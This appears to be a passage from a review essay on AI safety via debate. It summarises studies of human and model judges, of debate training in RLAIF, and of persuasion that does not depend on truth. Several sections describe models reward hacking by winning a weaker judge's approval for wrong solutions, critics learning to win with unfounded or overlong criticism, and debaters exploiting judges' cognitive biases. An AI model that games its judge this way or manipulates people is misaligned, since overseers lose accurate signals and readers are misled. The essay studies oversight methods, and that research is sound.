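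In consultancy, where judges heard a single adviser, their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a scale from 0 to 100, although slightly fewer of them were right. After a debate, it rose from 58 to 68. A supervisor who relied on one persuasive adviser might therefore become much more confident without having learned anything.

Confidence after a debate was more informative. Carro and colleagues combined these judges with others who read a debate and then discussed it in groups. After the debate, 61% of the judges were right, compared with 74% of those who were at least 75 points confident. Raising the threshold to 85 points increased accuracy only to 75% and left barely more than a quarter of the verdicts. A supervisor could accept the confident verdicts and leave the other questions open.

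The researchers also sorted judges into groups of three after the fact and counted their votes. The majority was right in 43% of groups before the debate and in 63% afterwards. Giving confident judges more weight raised the post-debate figure to 65%. In a separate experiment, reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 52% to 63%. Those who had read the same debate then discussed it in a chat room for three to ten minutes, and their accuracy stayed at 63%. Counting several independent opinions seems to have been more useful than discussion.

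In 2025, Salman Rahman and colleagues had already studied judges' prior beliefs, using claims about Covid-19 and climate change. They compared people who held mainstream views with sceptics, and found that debate worked better than consultancy. These subjects are more like the ones people usually argue about than mirror-image molecules are, and people's beliefs about them are probably harder to change. The gains were smaller than in the later study, but the judges had started with more correct answers. Each participant also judged more than one debate, so what they learned from the first could have affected how they judged the next. Carro and colleagues avoided this by showing each person only one.

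### Models judging stronger models

In training by debate, models would have to do much of the judging. Carro and colleagues had eight models judge the same debates, with mixed results. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be chance. The much smaller Gemma-3-4B fell from 72% to 48%.

The larger models probably knew many of the answers already, so they could learn little from the debates and might be confused by them. The researchers tried to make models ignorant by writing a false general belief into their instructions. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy then rose from 4% before the debates to 20% after them, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 13% to 8%. These figures are hard to interpret because the researchers instructed each model both to answer from the assigned point of view and to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model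 that kept its false belief may have been following the first instruction.

Juries of models did not solve the problem. Increasing a jury from three copies of one model to seven did not significantly improve accuracy, as expected if the copies all make the same mistakes. Requiring three copies to reach a consensus lowered their accuracy from 49% to 44%. When seven copies discussed the case without having to agree, outnumbered judges abandoned a right answer 17% of the time but corrected a wrong one only 9% of the time. Mixed juries, made up of different models with different personas, showed the opposite pattern, and discussion raised the accuracy of seven-member mixed juries from 58% to 64%. This fits the theoretical case for varied juries, although the researchers varied the models and personas together and can't tell which helped.

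Elasky and colleagues studied when debate helps a model judge. They used 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles that require inferring a rule from examples. A strong model, the proposer, wrote a solution and argued for it. A critic, the same model in another role, said whether it agreed and why. A weaker judge then decided whether the solution was correct. The judge saw the whole problem and solution, so any gain had to come from better checking rather than from learning about text hidden from the judge.

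Each judge's final score was the average of two separate scores, one for correct solutions and one for incorrect solutions. Accuracy alone would overrate a judge that approves everything. If 80 out of 100 solutions are correct, such a judge is 80% accurate, but its averaged score is only about 44 out of 100.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain over consultancy, in points | Correct verdicts in which the judge did its own checking, consultancy and debate |
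|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 | 99% and 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% and 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% and 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 | 82% and 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 67% and 53% |

Debate helped in the first three pairings and made no detectable difference in the other two. The gain in the first pairing fell to 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions. Where debate helped, judges approved wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected correct ones about as often as they did without debate. Approving wrong solutions is especially harmful in training because it rewards the model for bad work.

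Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions for a gain. The critic must be better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones than the judge is alone, and the judge must treat the critic's statement as a claim to check. The judges in the last two pairings often summarised the critic's statement instead of testing it. In all five pairings, the critics were better at checking solutions than at writing them, so that alone was not enough for a gain.

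Both conditions held in the three successful pairings and neither held in the other two, so the trial can't show which matters more. The judges that failed to check were also among the weaker ones. In *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), Elasky and colleagues add a set of mathematics problems and say more simply that the judge must be above a certain level of capability. A developer could at least test a judge and critic on questions with known answers before relying on them elsewhere.

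The gain from debate does not seem to come just from using more computing power. On the programming problems, giving the judge two independent consultants instead of one did not close the gap.

### What debaters learn in training

In the trials by Carro and colleagues and Elasky and colleagues, the debaters used the skills they already had. Irving originally proposed training models by debate, so that they learn whatever ways of arguing win. An early attempt at such training did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reported the first success, on reading-comprehension questions where each debater had to defend an assigned answer.

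Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, studied a more ambitious version at Google DeepMind. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) trains a model on rewards that another model decides. Its main weakness is reward hacking, where the model learns to earn rewards without doing the task well. Judge hacking is a form of reward hacking.

The researchers trained a model on competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. They knew the answers but did not use them in training, so they could check whether the solutions the judge approved were correct. In the comparison condition, the model wrote a solution and the judge approved or rejected it. The judge's approval rose throughout training, but the share of correct answers rose at first and then fell, because the model was learning to write solutions that won the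 judge's approval whether or not they were right.

In the debate condition, the same model also learned to play a critic, which wrote a short argument against each solution and earned more reward when the solver earned less. The judge's verdicts stayed about as reliable as they were at the start, and the solver's accuracy did not collapse after its peak.

The best accuracy was 74.7% with debate, compared with 72.6% without it. A model that the researchers trained directly on the true answers reached 77.3%. Debate therefore recovered about 45% of the possible improvement:

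(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 0.45

This amounts to only two percentage points. Kenton and colleagues consider it more important that accuracy stayed near its peak. Without an answer key, developers can't tell when a model has begun to deceive its judge, so they don't know when to stop training. A method that still works when they train for too long is therefore safer than one that requires them to stop at the right time.

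Rewards also mattered more than instructions. Some solvers were instructed to give wrong answers, but they learned during training to ignore this and solve the problems correctly, presumably because a correct solution is easier to defend. The same pressure made critics less honest. Those instructed to confirm correct solutions often conceded early in training but rarely did so by the end.

Lennie Wells and colleagues reported a less favourable result in 2026. They also trained models on mathematics by debate, with a weaker model as judge. The proposed solutions became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with unfounded criticism, and the judge rejected more and more correct solutions.

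The solver could improve while the judge got worse, as long as the judge still accepted correct solutions more often than incorrect ones. Suppose the judge accepts only 20% of correct solutions and 5% of incorrect ones. A correct solution is still four times as likely to earn a reward as an incorrect one, so training still pushes the solver toward correct solutions. But anyone who relied on the verdicts would be badly misled, because the judge rejects most correct solutions.

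Kenton and colleagues attribute part of the difference to the task. Wells and colleagues trained a model that could already solve most of their problems, and they restricted how much it could reason. Kenton's team used harder problems and more capable models. They also limited the length of critiques, and they think debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. The two results are therefore less opposed than they look, because debate can make a model better at the task even when its critic has learned to fool the judge, but keeping the judge reliable takes extra measures.

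Both teams worked on mathematics, where a short final answer is either right or wrong. The judge in the DeepMind experiments only had to decide whether that answer was correct. Developers most need help with work that has no such answer, such as a research plan, where flaws in a plausible argument may be harder to spot.

### Persuasion that does not depend on truth

These experiments impaired a model's judgment, but people's judgment has systematic weaknesses too. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested some of these weaknesses on 369 people in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. Each person read one AI-written debate about a detective story and chose the culprit. Both debaters had to keep to the facts of the story. In most of the debates, the researchers had altered one side's speeches to exploit a known bias. That side sometimes accused the real culprit and sometimes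 an innocent suspect.

The changes moved verdicts towards the altered side by 8.6 percentage points on average, with a plausible range of about 3 to 14. In a debate that would otherwise have split readers evenly, about 59% would choose the altered side. The researchers tried four kinds of manipulation, which seemed about equally effective, but there were too few readers to establish the effect of any single one.

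The 8.6 points may overstate what ordinary attempts at manipulation would achieve, because Liu and colleagues first tested each altered debate on six model judges and kept it only if at least one moved towards the altered side and none moved away. But the debaters were following instructions, and debaters that train against a judge for thousands of rounds could find more effective methods. If both sides learn the same methods, their effects might partly cancel out, but the judge would still face more distraction from the better argument.

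Readers who recognised the manipulation seemed to resist it. Of the 88 people who correctly said which side had used it, 48% chose that side, compared with 63% of the others. But readers answered this question after giving their verdicts, so some may have called a side biased only because they had already rejected it.

Readers were also right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% of the time when it spoke second. Speaking order may not explain the difference, because the study used only four stories and the same side always spoke first in each. The two stories in which the side accusing the real culprit spoke first may just have been easier. Carro and colleagues dealt with this problem by having both debaters write each turn at the same time and showing the speeches in both orders.

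*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. The AI systems were more persuasive than laypeople, the winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and world championship debaters. The experts could choose their subjects, research them beforehand and practise for hours, and they could win a £1,000 bonus. In the last experiment, an AI system was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to donate real money to Save the Children.

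The AI system's advantage seemed to come from producing more information more quickly. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, coached experts could match it. These conversations were between a persuader and the person to be persuaded, so they resemble consultancy more than debate. An equally fast opponent might expose false claims, but the judge would then have twice as much to read.

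### Rounds, assigned sides and limits on length

In theory, further rounds narrow a dispute until the judge can settle what remains. The trials so far offer little evidence of this. Elasky and colleagues removed the rebuttals from their debates, leaving only the solution and the critic's first statement. In the pairings where debate had helped, the judge gave the same verdict as it had with the rebuttals 94% to 99% of the time, and its accuracy did not measurably change. They suggest that, for a single verdict, one independent critique is nearly as good as a debate and uses fewer resources.

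Kenton and colleagues likewise saw no benefit from letting the solver answer the critic when they used their ordinary judge. They then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its written response to fewer than fifty words. With this weaker judge, letting the solver reply did help, making it almost as accurate as it had been with the ordinary judge and no rebuttal. A rebuttal therefore seems to make up for some of what a judge can't work out alone, and to add little when the judge can check the answer directly.

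That would explain why rounds appear to matter more in the debate over the sports club's accounts than in these trials. The club's judge could check only one entry and needed the debaters to find it for him. A judge who can test a program on her own example needs a second speech less. The trials also didn't use the long, obfuscated arguments that in theory cause the most trouble, so they can't show how many rounds such arguments would need.

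Studies also differ in whether debaters choose their sides. Carro and colleagues assigned them, so one debater always had to defend a falsehood. This allows a clean comparison but makes consultancy look weak, because the single adviser is lying half the time. Elasky and colleagues let the consultant defend its own solution and let the critic agree with it. Debate still did better than consultancy in three pairings. This is stronger evidence for debate than a win over a consultant told to lie.

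A critic that is allowed to agree also gives the judge more information, since an objection means less from someone who objects to everything. The devil's advocates that Nemeth studied had a similar weakness. In the training experiments by Kenton and colleagues, the critic received a higher reward whenever the judge rejected a solution, even a correct one. Allowing draws did not help in early trials. The researchers also tried rewarding the critic for leading the judge to the true verdict, but the critic improved only slowly. They suspect that the judge's verdicts responded too little to the critic's arguments, or were too inconsistent, for the critic to learn from them.

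Limits on length had a clearer effect. When Kenton and colleagues set no limit on critiques, the critic wrote more and more and soon won almost every time. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but also kept the critic from properly explaining subtle errors. Together with the experiment on human persuaders, this suggests that length itself can overwhelm a judge.

Longer tweets, by contrast, more often contained reasons and checked facts. The two findings are compatible, because 23 words is too few to explain much, while a critic with no limit can write more than the judge will examine. The best length probably depends on how much the judge has time to check. It might be a few hundred words for a judge with ten minutes, and it was many times that for the Rootclaim judges, who each worked for about 100 hours.

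### Why long human disputes may be different

The judges in all these trials were told that one answer was right and the other wrong. In Carro's human experiment, one of the two statements was always true, so any reason to doubt one was a reason to believe the other. When people disagree about a new road, both sides may be wrong, so rejecting one side's traffic forecast does not show that the other's is right.

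The need for known answers also restricts which questions researchers can use. They choose ones they can check, such as whether a program works or who stole a necklace in a detective story. The evidence on these is usually enough to settle the matter, whereas much of the difficulty in the debate about the origin of Covid-19 was that important evidence was missing or unreliable. Even an answer key can contain mistakes, as Carro and colleagues wrote their statements themselves and did not have experts verify them.

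The judges had very little time, and Carro and colleagues told them not to consult the internet, books or any other outside source. A reader of a long written exchange can look up a quotation, ask someone who knows the subject and return a week later. This might make manipulation less effective, or it might give the reader more time to collect support for what they already believed.

Most importantly, the trials measured the judge's verdict, not whether the debaters learned anything. The researchers count a debate as a success if the judge is right, even if neither copy of the model has changed its position. Temple wants one of the debaters to discover a mistake. A rebuttal that doesn't change the judge's verdict could still lead an opponent to check her source, but a trial that scores only verdicts would record it as useless.

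Some of these differences would be easy to remove. Researchers could repeat the experiment with the same statements and give half the judges a week, permission to look things up and a chance to question both sides. Because the researchers would still know which statements were true, they could see whether these changes made the judges more accurate or only more confident.
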